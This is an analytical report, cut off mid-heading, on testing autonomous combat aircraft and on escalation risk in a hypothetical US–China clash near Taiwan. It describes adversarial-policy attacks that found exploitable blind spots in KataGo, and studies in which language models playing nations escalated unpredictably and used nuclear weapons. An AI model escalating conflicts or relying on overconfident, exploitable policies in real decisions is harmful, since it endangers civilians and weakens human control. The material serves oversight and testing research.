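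In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drones learned to chase each other, but some crashed when the opponent hovered or flew erratically. The researchers warn that agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent tend to forget how to handle earlier ones.

Training against more varied opponents, like those in Heron's training league, does help. The pursuit drones in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) did better against outside opponents after training against a mixture of learned and hand-written ones. Varied training also made agents harder to exploit in a two-player fighting task described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

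### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

The most thorough study of such gaps is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. There was some reason to expect it to resist attack, because idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

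How far a real program falls short of that is its exploitability. For a game that gives both players equal chances, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi'\text{ beats }\pi)-0.5$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all possible opponents. Nobody can check every opponent in Go, but any attacker that someone finds sets a minimum.

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker by playing against it. The attacker could enter any position into the frozen network and get its output, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. A hand-written rule stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched version,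 which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it.

Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go program plays better if it searches more positions before each move, and researchers count this search in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker, which loses to human amateurs, beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games to the attacker.

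In most of these games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, often until the move before it lost the ring. A weapon with a similar flaw would be hard to supervise, because a rule that returned control to people when the software's confidence was low would not have taken effect. Ordinary use had not revealed the weakness either. Many people had played against KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

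KataGo's developer then added positions from the ring attack to its training. The old attacker stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer.

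| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Best win rate of a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Original attacker never won | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier attackers won a few per cent of games | 90% |
| Different type of neural network | Original attacker won 2.5% | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player would handle them easily. The new type of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

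The defences did help. Blocking any one known attack took little computing, and new attacks took more computing than before. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, so faster ways to find them might eventually produce a robust program.

Go should be an easy case, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and the program is superhuman. These attackers, however, had a copy of the program to practise on. The ring attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs that it had never trained on. China could not practise on an American jet's software unless it captured or stole a copy. But a human expert learned the ring attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time,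 so an enemy who saw enough of a weapon's behaviour might not need the software.

These experiments are strong evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still have a serious weakness, and that a deliberate search can find it. They are weaker evidence that two systems would encounter such a weakness by chance.

### Unfamiliar aircraft and opponents in simulated air combat

In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) present a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire at targets they see only on their sensors. They trained a policy on the F-16 alone, then had it fly four other aircraft without retraining. The policy chooses a heading, height and speed and decides when to fire, while a separate controller moves the rudder and other control surfaces. In the adapted tests, each aircraft had a controller tuned to it. In the other tests, every aircraft used the F-16's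 controller. Each figure below comes from 960 fights.

| Aircraft | Wins with adapted controller | Wins with F-16 controller |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Average of the four unfamiliar aircraft | 45.5% | 13.2% |

The average win rate of 45.5% is encouraging, but rates ranged from 22% to 80% across the aircraft. A team that had tested the policy only on the F-15 would have had little warning of its lower win rate on the F/A-18. Training on all five aircraft raised the F/A-18's win rate to 33.5%. However, the opponent followed the same fixed script in every fight, so the experiment tested the policy flying unfamiliar aircraft but not fighting an unfamiliar enemy.

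Other studies vary the opponent more, but usually only among policies that the researchers made. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues trained teams of simulated aircraft that won 90% of three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights. The opposing teams combined the same three learned behaviours that the trained teams had faced in training, but attacked more often. The researchers caution that the design may adapt poorly to new scenarios.

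Li, Liu and Gao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warn in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) that training against fixed opponents or by simple self-play makes policies fit those opponents too closely. One version of their agent trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty and had a high win rate, which they attribute mainly to this overfitting. The full version did well in 1,000 simulated fights against each of several other learning methods, but those opponents had trained in the same simulator with the same set of possible actions.

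A simulation also cannot reveal the effects of anything its programmers left out. Sun and Tan say their simulation models electronic warfare, communications, weather, terrain and countermeasures incompletely, although most of these would be important over the Taiwan Strait. When the policy decides to fire, the simulator's own logic picks the target, so the win rates don't show whether the policy would spare an airliner. In all three studies the two sides are already fighting when the simulation starts, so none tests whether an ambiguous turn would set off the first shot.

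### A learned pilot in a real F-16

The X-62A flights are the best public evidence that testing can take a learned policy safely from a simulator into a real jet. According to The Washington Times (2024), an AI agent first controlled the aircraft in December 2022 and first flew it against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. *ACE*, DARPA's summary of the programme, describes these as the first in-air tests of their kind and reports that they continued in 2024.

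The agents had practised in billions of simulated fights, where they consistently beat human pilots. A DARPA official explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added the limits before the live fights, fixing a gap in the specification similar to the kind AlphaDogfight had exposed.

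*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that, once in the air, the agents first fought simulated adversaries. They then flew against the crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, moving on to attacks and finishing with nose-to-nose passes. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), states that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

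This is progress, since the Air Force had previously kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because of the risk. But 21 flights is a very small sample. Even if none had involved a takeover and all had been independent trials of one system, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% per flight, by the rule of $3/n$. The team actually retrained agents daily and reprogrammed them overnight, so the flights tested a series of different versions.

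Who won is classified, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents coped with pilots who were trying to beat them. The F-16 pilots also flew agreed set-ups under safety rules, which a Chinese opponent would not do. The flights show that engineers can make a learned policy fly safely near another aircraft, but they were not designed to test how it would behave towards an enemy the team had never met.

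### What testing missed in Patriot

Patriot had been in service for about two decades when the Iraq war began in 2003. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, got no response when it queried the aircraft's identity electronically, and fired in self-defence.

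The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

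On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, which brought the deaths to three. After an investigation, US Central Command concluded that the unit had mistaken the jet for an incoming ballistic missile.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It judged the system a success against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but found that its largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, a problem that training exercises had already exposed many times. Testing had therefore failed both because its conditions did not resemble the war closely enough and because the military had not fixed a fault that the exercises revealed.

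The panel also pointed out that even a rare error had many chances to occur. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot units, so Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the chance of a fatal error is one in a million each time, 3 million observations will produce about three such errors. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a fatal error to show that the rate is below one in a million. Only simulation can supply that many trials, and a simulation with the wrong assumptions would repeat the same mistake in all of them.

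### Who does the testing

The United States now has more aircraft for testing autonomy, including the CCAs and the converted F-16s, but fewer people to check the results independently. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the Pentagon's leaders. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He argued that much of the office's work was redundant, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

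The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so this does not necessarily reduce the number of flights. But it leaves fewer outsiders to check whether a test resembled a war and whether anyone fixed the faults it found, and Patriot's history suggests that both checks are needed.

Far less is public about how the Chinese military tests its weapons. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported a flight test in which an AI-controlled drone beat one piloted from the ground in a fight lasting about 90 seconds. Most other evidence comes from research papers. One of the two researchers behind *BVR Sim* works at the Chinese air force's engineering university in Xi'an, and the Academy of Sciences team lists the step from simulation to real aircraft as future work. These papers suggest that Chinese researchers understand the problem of unfamiliar opponents, but they don't show how much testing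 a weapon gets before the military fields it, or whether anyone independent can block its fielding.

### What a convincing test would look like

A convincing test would measure more than how often a weapon wins. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on competitive Pokémon, scores an agent separately in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, then trains an opponent specifically to beat it. Weapons testers could do the same but count wrong targets and unprovoked shots instead of victories.

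Testers would first have to freeze the exact software and settings that the force would use in a war. They would then give a copy to several teams with no stake in the programme, along with enough computing power to search for ways to make the weapon fail. The developers should not see these teams' tactics beforehand, or they might train the weapon to beat only those tactics. The scenarios would have to include airliners, jammed links and an enemy that backs away. Testers could repeat a sample of the scenarios in live flights to check the simulator, and they would need to run another round of tests after every significant software update.

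Testers also need some way to judge how much they have missed. A method from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the failures that turned up only once. If each opponent exposes at most one type of failure, the chance that the next opponent will expose a new one is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of opponents tried and $f_1$ is the number of failure types that exactly one of them exposed. For example, if 200 opponents exposed eight types of failure just once each, the next would have about a 4% chance of exposing something new. If every failure had turned up several times, the estimate would be close to zero.

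The estimate assumes that the next opponent will resemble the previous ones, but Chinese software may not. Only a trial with both countries' systems could remove the need for that assumption, and neither government is likely to share its software.

Testers can still check the safeguards that limit the damage when a weapon encounters something new. They could test whether a jet holds its fire and withdraws when an opponent behaves strangely, but KataGo's misplaced confidence suggests that software may not detect when it faces a situation it can't handle. A cap on the number of missiles a jet may fire before a person renews its permission doesn't depend on the software detecting this, and engineers can verify the cap without knowing anything about the enemy.

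## Whether a clash between machines would grow into a wider war

Because testing cannot find every failure before a war, much depends on how governments respond to the first one. Some analysts expect a clash like the hypothetical one over the strait to spread, because machines act quickly and are poor at sending and reading signals of restraint. Others expect it to stop there, because nobody dies when a drone goes down and leaders can therefore let the matter drop. Researchers have tested both ideas in wargames, in which people play through an invented crisis, and the results can be compared with a few real incidents.

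### When a drone goes down

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 players, all with military experience, to seven teams. Each team acted as planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis. In the scenario, the hostile state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, a friendly neighbouring country. The scenario was the same for every team except that four learned the plane was an unarmed Predator drone, while three learned it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

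None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert and a show of force by aircraft. They joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams chose targets such as a missile battery and military hangars, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

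Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes in any case. Random assignment would then put exactly those three in the crewed group with probability

$$\frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}}=\frac{1}{35}\approx 3\%$$

The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anybody dies.

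Real incidents follow a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, because the roughly 150 deaths they might cause would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board the aircraft. This fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but by Trump's account the United States still came close to launching a deadly strike over the loss of a drone.

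There is less evidence about Chinese leaders. Lin-Greenberg's survey covered only American officers, and he suggests repeating the games with players from other countries. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. China protested and refused a call from the US defense secretary, but did not retaliate with force. However, the balloon's route left Beijing with a weak case, and China would find it harder to overlook the shooting down of four armed jets near Taiwan.

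The drone in Lin-Greenberg's games was also unarmed and came under attack, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire first. If the American jets over the strait destroyed four Chinese drones, leaders in Beijing would face a decision somewhat like the one the drone teams faced. If the jets hit the airliner or a crewed Chinese fighter, these results would give no reason to expect restraint, because the response depends on whether the target had people in it, even when the attacker is uncrewed.

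### More incidents, each less dangerous

Restraint after each loss may encourage governments to take more risks with drones. In *Game of Drones*, an earlier account of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg (2019) expected states to send drones into disputed airspace more often than crewed aircraft, and noted that China already flew them near islands that Japan controls. He also reported that another wargame supported the idea that leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

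If $N$ incidents happen in a year and each has an independent probability $e$ of leading to war, the yearly risk of war is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If crewed patrols produced 5 incidents a year, each with a 1% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk would be about 4.9%. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.2% but raised the number of incidents to 40, the risk would rise to about 7.7%. In this example, replacing crews with drones makes war less likely only if the number of incidents grows less than about fivefold. Nobody has measured either figure for the United States and China.

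One incident may also make the next more dangerous. One of the drone teams planned to protect later drone flights with crewed fighters and threatened to use force if attacked again. The next Katunian missile could then have killed a pilot, and the Americans would already have promised to respond. Lin-Greenberg also expects a military to lose its restraint if repeated attacks seriously weaken it.

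Deaths do not always lead to escalation. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, but neither used force. China released the crew after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

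After the EP-3 collision, the two governments had 11 days to agree on a few sentences, and no further collisions occurred in that time. With uncrewed jets, a shared software fault could cause several collisions. The American crew could also describe what happened when they got home, while an investigation of two uncrewed jets would depend on software and flight data that each military would want to keep secret.

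### RAND's game with machines on both sides

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) presents a wargame closer to a clash over the Taiwan Strait. The game is set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used these settings to show resolve. China also had a central AI decision-support system called Laoshi. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, describes the game move by move.

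China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but the ship was too old-fashioned to rely much on the system. American and Japanese ships then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The ships' missile defences were set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

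The more serious trouble began when China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, a move the Americans could not understand. The blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines and drones to keep civilian ships from leaving port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

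RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in the Foundation's account two misjudgements seem more important. The Americans could not tell what goal China's AI was pursuing with the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk because no one would die. The account gives less support to speed as the cause, since the fully autonomous missile defences did not start a clash and the allies sank the submarine after losses that had built up over several moves.

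The game therefore showed some of the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found, but it did not last. Sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft led to a deadly response, even though neither had killed anyone.

In RAND's analysis, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are physically at risk, as was mostly the case for the United States and Japan in its war game. It is most likely when those roles are reversed, which was closer to the Chinese position. A drawback of the US and Japanese arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate. In the hypothetical clash over the strait, machines would both make the decisions and take the losses on each side, a combination that neither side mainly relied on in RAND's game.

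RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such a crisis would end in missile attacks, because its outcome may have been unusual. The players' confusion over the blockade is evidence about people, but the machines were fictional and their speed was the designers' assumption.

RAND also inferred from the game that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a ship with 300 sailors would almost force a government to respond, so the ship's presence is a credible warning. Losing a drone does not create the same pressure, and an enemy may know that. An enemy that expects restraint after a clash could therefore be more tempted to make the first attack.

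### When nobody knows how much a rival relies on AI

The American confusion over the blockade raises the question of how leaders would act if they did not know what role AI played on the other side. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested this in two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown. Everything else was the same, and the rival followed a script that escalated towards nuclear war.

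In the first round, before any shooting, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concluded that AI is not escalatory in itself.

The exercises were too small to support a conclusion that broad. Suppose the groups had 15 and 14 players and about half of all players would normally choose a certain response. To count as statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference between the groups would have to be roughly

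$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{15}+\frac{0.25}{14}}\approx 0.36$$

or 36 percentage points. The result makes a huge effect unlikely but could easily miss one that would matter in a crisis. It also concerns a rival that uses AI throughout its intelligence and military staffs, which is different from a rival whose jets can open fire by themselves.

In the discussions, players who lacked the estimate wanted more diplomatic contact, and also more surveillance to find out how the rival used AI. Some feared that the rival's warning software would misclassify the extra surveillance as hostile. CSIS answers that war is rare, so software trained on past crises should classify surveillance flights as routine. That is plausible for a warning system trained on years of peacetime patrols, but much less so for air-combat software trained in a simulator where every encounter was already a fight.

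CSIS is more worried about what happens once the two sides are fighting below the nuclear level. It expects each side to attack the sensors, data links and command centres that the other's software depends on, and concludes that poor intelligence about those systems then makes escalation more likely.

Restraint can fail to prevent a war, as it did in a simulated crisis at George Mason University. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes an exercise in which a council of people and a council run by AI each advised the United States in the same crisis. The human council escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war, and China backed down. The AI council acted more cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan. Americans played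 the Chinese side, so the outcome mainly reflects how Americans think China would respond to weakness.

### When a machine kills people by mistake

None of the games described so far began with a malfunction that killed people, but the one in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer. It put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise the US president on a crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faced a large number of small boats from China's maritime militia, a force of fishing and other civilian vessels that supports the Chinese navy. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams were told that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and the description of its crew's training also varied between teams. Neither difference had a significant effect on what the teams recommended.

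In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of what the team had advised. It misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams learned that the weapon had not worked as intended, and then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. China's attitude affected their choices.

Most teams acted aggressively after the accident, by the researchers' classification. This included 94% of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move and 65% of those that had tried to calm the crisis. Every team experienced the accident, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have become aggressive without it.

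These players also represented the side that had fired, and they knew the casualties were unintended. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that. Suppose it thinks at first that there is a 30% chance of an accident. A government that had made a mistake would certainly say so, but suppose a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident 80% of the time. After hearing the claim, Chinese leaders should put the chance of an accident at

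$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times0.8}\approx 35\%$$

The statement barely changes the estimate, because a liar would make it too. An action that an attacker would not want to take is more convincing. If the United States grounded every jet of the type involved, and a deliberate attacker would do so only 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 81%. But grounding the jets would be very risky in a crisis over Taiwan, because China might exploit their absence. During a war, the United States might refuse to ground them even after a real accident.

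An experiment could test the decision that most affects whether a clash spreads. It would put teams in China's position, tell some that a person had ordered the shot and others that software had made a mistake, and vary the evidence the other side offered. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models run a simulated country have had much more publicity than any of these games, but they are more relevant to software that advises leaders than to uncrewed jets.

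In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight fictional nations. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues ran their own Taiwan game with three models and compared how often the models and the human teams chose each of 21 possible actions. The rates were similar for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now several generations old.

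*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used newer models to simulate crises between nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, featured in 95% of the simulations. That figure applies only to the models and crises Payne tested, and critics have asked how much of it results from the study's design.

*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized one design choice in Payne's simulation. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, but never with a less escalatory one. Even a small chance of such errors adds up over a long game. If the chance were 5% per choice, for example, a game with 30 choices would have nearly an 80% chance of at least one error.

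League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result when they simulated their own crisis in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their models avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons once the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they cannot say which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suggest instead that models escalate because they learned from texts full of coercion and nuclear strategy.

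Repeating the simulation a thousand times would not settle this, because every run would share the same bias. League and Dawson propose keeping one model and one crisis fixed while changing the goals and the format of the moves separately. Until somebody does that, the 95% figure is a reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but not an estimate of how likely nuclear war would be if leaders used one.

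### From a conventional strike to nuclear danger

A war could become nuclear without either side planning it if a non-nuclear attack damaged something that nuclear forces also used. The physicist James Acton calls this overlap entanglement, and his *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) argues that vulnerable command systems make it especially dangerous. The following scenario starts after fighting over Taiwan has begun.

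| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The United States attacks missile units, radars or command posts in mainland China. | Assumed: the president would have to approve it. |
| Some of these targets also serve China's nuclear forces. | Documented for some missiles, but less certain for particular radars and command posts. |
| An American weapon destroys one of them. | Assumed, though likely in a large campaign. |
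| Chinese leaders think the United States is attacking their ability to retaliate. | Assumed: no war has tested this. |
| China moves its nuclear missiles or prepares them for launch. | Assumed, though it would be a natural way to protect them. |
| The United States mistakes this for preparation for an attack, and one side uses a nuclear weapon. | Assumed, and it would require leaders to make an extreme decision. |

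The DF-26 missile is the clearest case of overlap between China's conventional and nuclear forces. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China's Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles. The DF-26 can reach the American base on Guam. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have a strong conventional military reason to destroy its launchers, because the missile threatens their airfields and ships.

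Even a small nuclear share would make an accident likely in a large campaign. Suppose 10% of the launchers in an area carry nuclear warheads, and American weapons destroy 20 launchers at random. The chance of destroying at least one nuclear launcher is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Crewed bombers and ordinary missiles could also hit a nuclear launcher by mistake, but a swarm that searches for mobile launchers by itself adds to the risk. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the swarm's classifier probably could not tell which from the outside. A rule against attacking possible nuclear launchers would therefore have to protect every DF-26, and commanders might reject it because it would also protect the conventional missiles aimed at Guam.

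Radars and command posts are less well documented. A radar can track both conventional and nuclear missiles, and a headquarters may pass orders to both kinds of unit, but outsiders do not know exactly which Chinese facilities do both jobs. CSIS warns that a military attacking its enemy's data networks must not blind the enemy so thoroughly that it fears a nuclear attack. If Chinese leaders lost a radar and could no longer reach some missile brigades, they might not be able to tell whether the Americans wanted air superiority over Taiwan or were about to destroy China's nuclear force.

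They could still wait for better information if they were confident that enough missiles would survive, a condition emphasised in Horowitz's theory of second-strike confidence. If they instead moved missiles out of their bases for safety, American satellites might detect the movement but not the reason for it. Any misreading would resemble the one in the clash between the jets, but people would have minutes or hours to think instead of seconds.

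China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which is a reason to doubt that it would escalate to nuclear use. But Chinese strategists have debated whether the pledge would still apply after a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces. Leaders might also accept a nuclear risk that they would not have taken for Taiwan alone if they came to believe that more was at stake. The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia*, which draws on two tabletop exercises, predicts that a war that began over Taiwan would become a struggle over China's position in the region and the world.

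## Whether the two governments will keep people able to intervene

People can stop a clash between machines only if they have time to understand it and can still communicate with the weapons. In a war over Taiwan they might have neither the time nor the communications, and each government would also worry about losing aircraft while waiting for human decisions. Both governments have promised to keep people in control, but most of their promises are loose enough to allow the hypothetical clash over the strait.

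### A hundred seconds

Suppose an American jet and a Chinese jet fly straight at each other at a combined speed of 600 metres per second. If the American jet first detects the other at 60 kilometres, they meet after

$$\frac{60{,}000}{600}=100\text{ seconds}$$

An operator on the ground has to approve any shot. The times below are invented.

| Step | Seconds | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
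| The jet detects the other aircraft and confirms its track | 12 | 52.8 km |
| The data reaches the operator | 3 | 51 km |
| The operator works out what is happening | 20 | 39 km |
| The operator checks the aircraft's identity | 25 | 24 km |
| The operator decides | 10 | 18 km |
| The order reaches the jet, which fires | 5 | 15 km |

The operator finishes with 25 seconds to spare, but the Chinese jet could have fired long before that. If commanders want the American jet to be able to fire by the time the two are 30 kilometres apart, the whole process can take only 50 seconds. The steps that don't involve the operator take 20 seconds, which leaves her 30 seconds for work that takes 55. She can just finish in time if she skips the identity check, the step that might have kept an airliner from being shot down.

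This gets worse when one operator handles reports from several jets. If four jets each report a different aircraft to her, she needs two minutes even without any identity checks.

The example exaggerates the time pressure by counting only from when the jet detects the other aircraft. Ground radars or a crewed plane might already have tracked the Chinese jet for half an hour, giving the operator time to identify it. Extra seconds also don't guarantee a good decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

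If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer intervene. The jet's software could still complete its part in under 20 seconds, but whether the jet then fires depends on the orders it already has. Holding fire is the safest choice for airliners, but it rewards jamming, since an enemy that broke the link in 60% of encounters would keep the American jets from firing in 60% of them. The pilot of a nearby crewed fighter might stay in contact with the jet over a short-range link that is harder to jam, though she may be busy with her own fight.

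Fear of the rival adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. Neither government can see how much the other has delegated, so each has a reason to prepare for an opponent that doesn't wait for human approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also thinks commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

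### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A military can require an operator to approve every shot an autonomous jet takes. It can instead have her supervise, in which case the jet announces a shot, waits a few seconds and fires unless she vetoes it. Or commanders can set limits on area, time and targets before take-off and let the jet choose within them. With only those limits, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

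A hypothetical comparison shows the trade-off. In 100 encounters, the software would fire every time if nothing stopped it, and 10 of the shots would be wrong. Jamming breaks the operator's link to the weapon in half of the encounters. When the link works, the operator stops 60% of the wrong shots and none of the right ones. Limits set in advance block half of the wrong shots and a fifth of the right ones.

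| Form of control | Right shots | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each shot | 45 | 2 |
| The operator has a veto, and the jet fires if the link is down | 90 | 7 |
| Limits set in advance only | 72 | 5 |

Switching from approval to a veto adds 45 right shots but also adds 5 wrong ones. A commander who is losing ships might accept that, while a government that fears shooting down an airliner might not. Combining the veto with the limits would give 72 right shots and 3.5 wrong ones, if the two work independently.

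Almost all of the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto comes from what the jet does when it receives no signal. If designers made the supervised jet hold its fire whenever the link failed, it would score the same as the jet that needs approval. A promise to keep a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" therefore means little unless one knows what the weapon does when its link is jammed.

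For the veto to work well, the jet must also wait long enough for the supervisor to understand the situation. If it waits 10 seconds and she needs 30, she can stop only the shots she was already worried about.

### What American rules require

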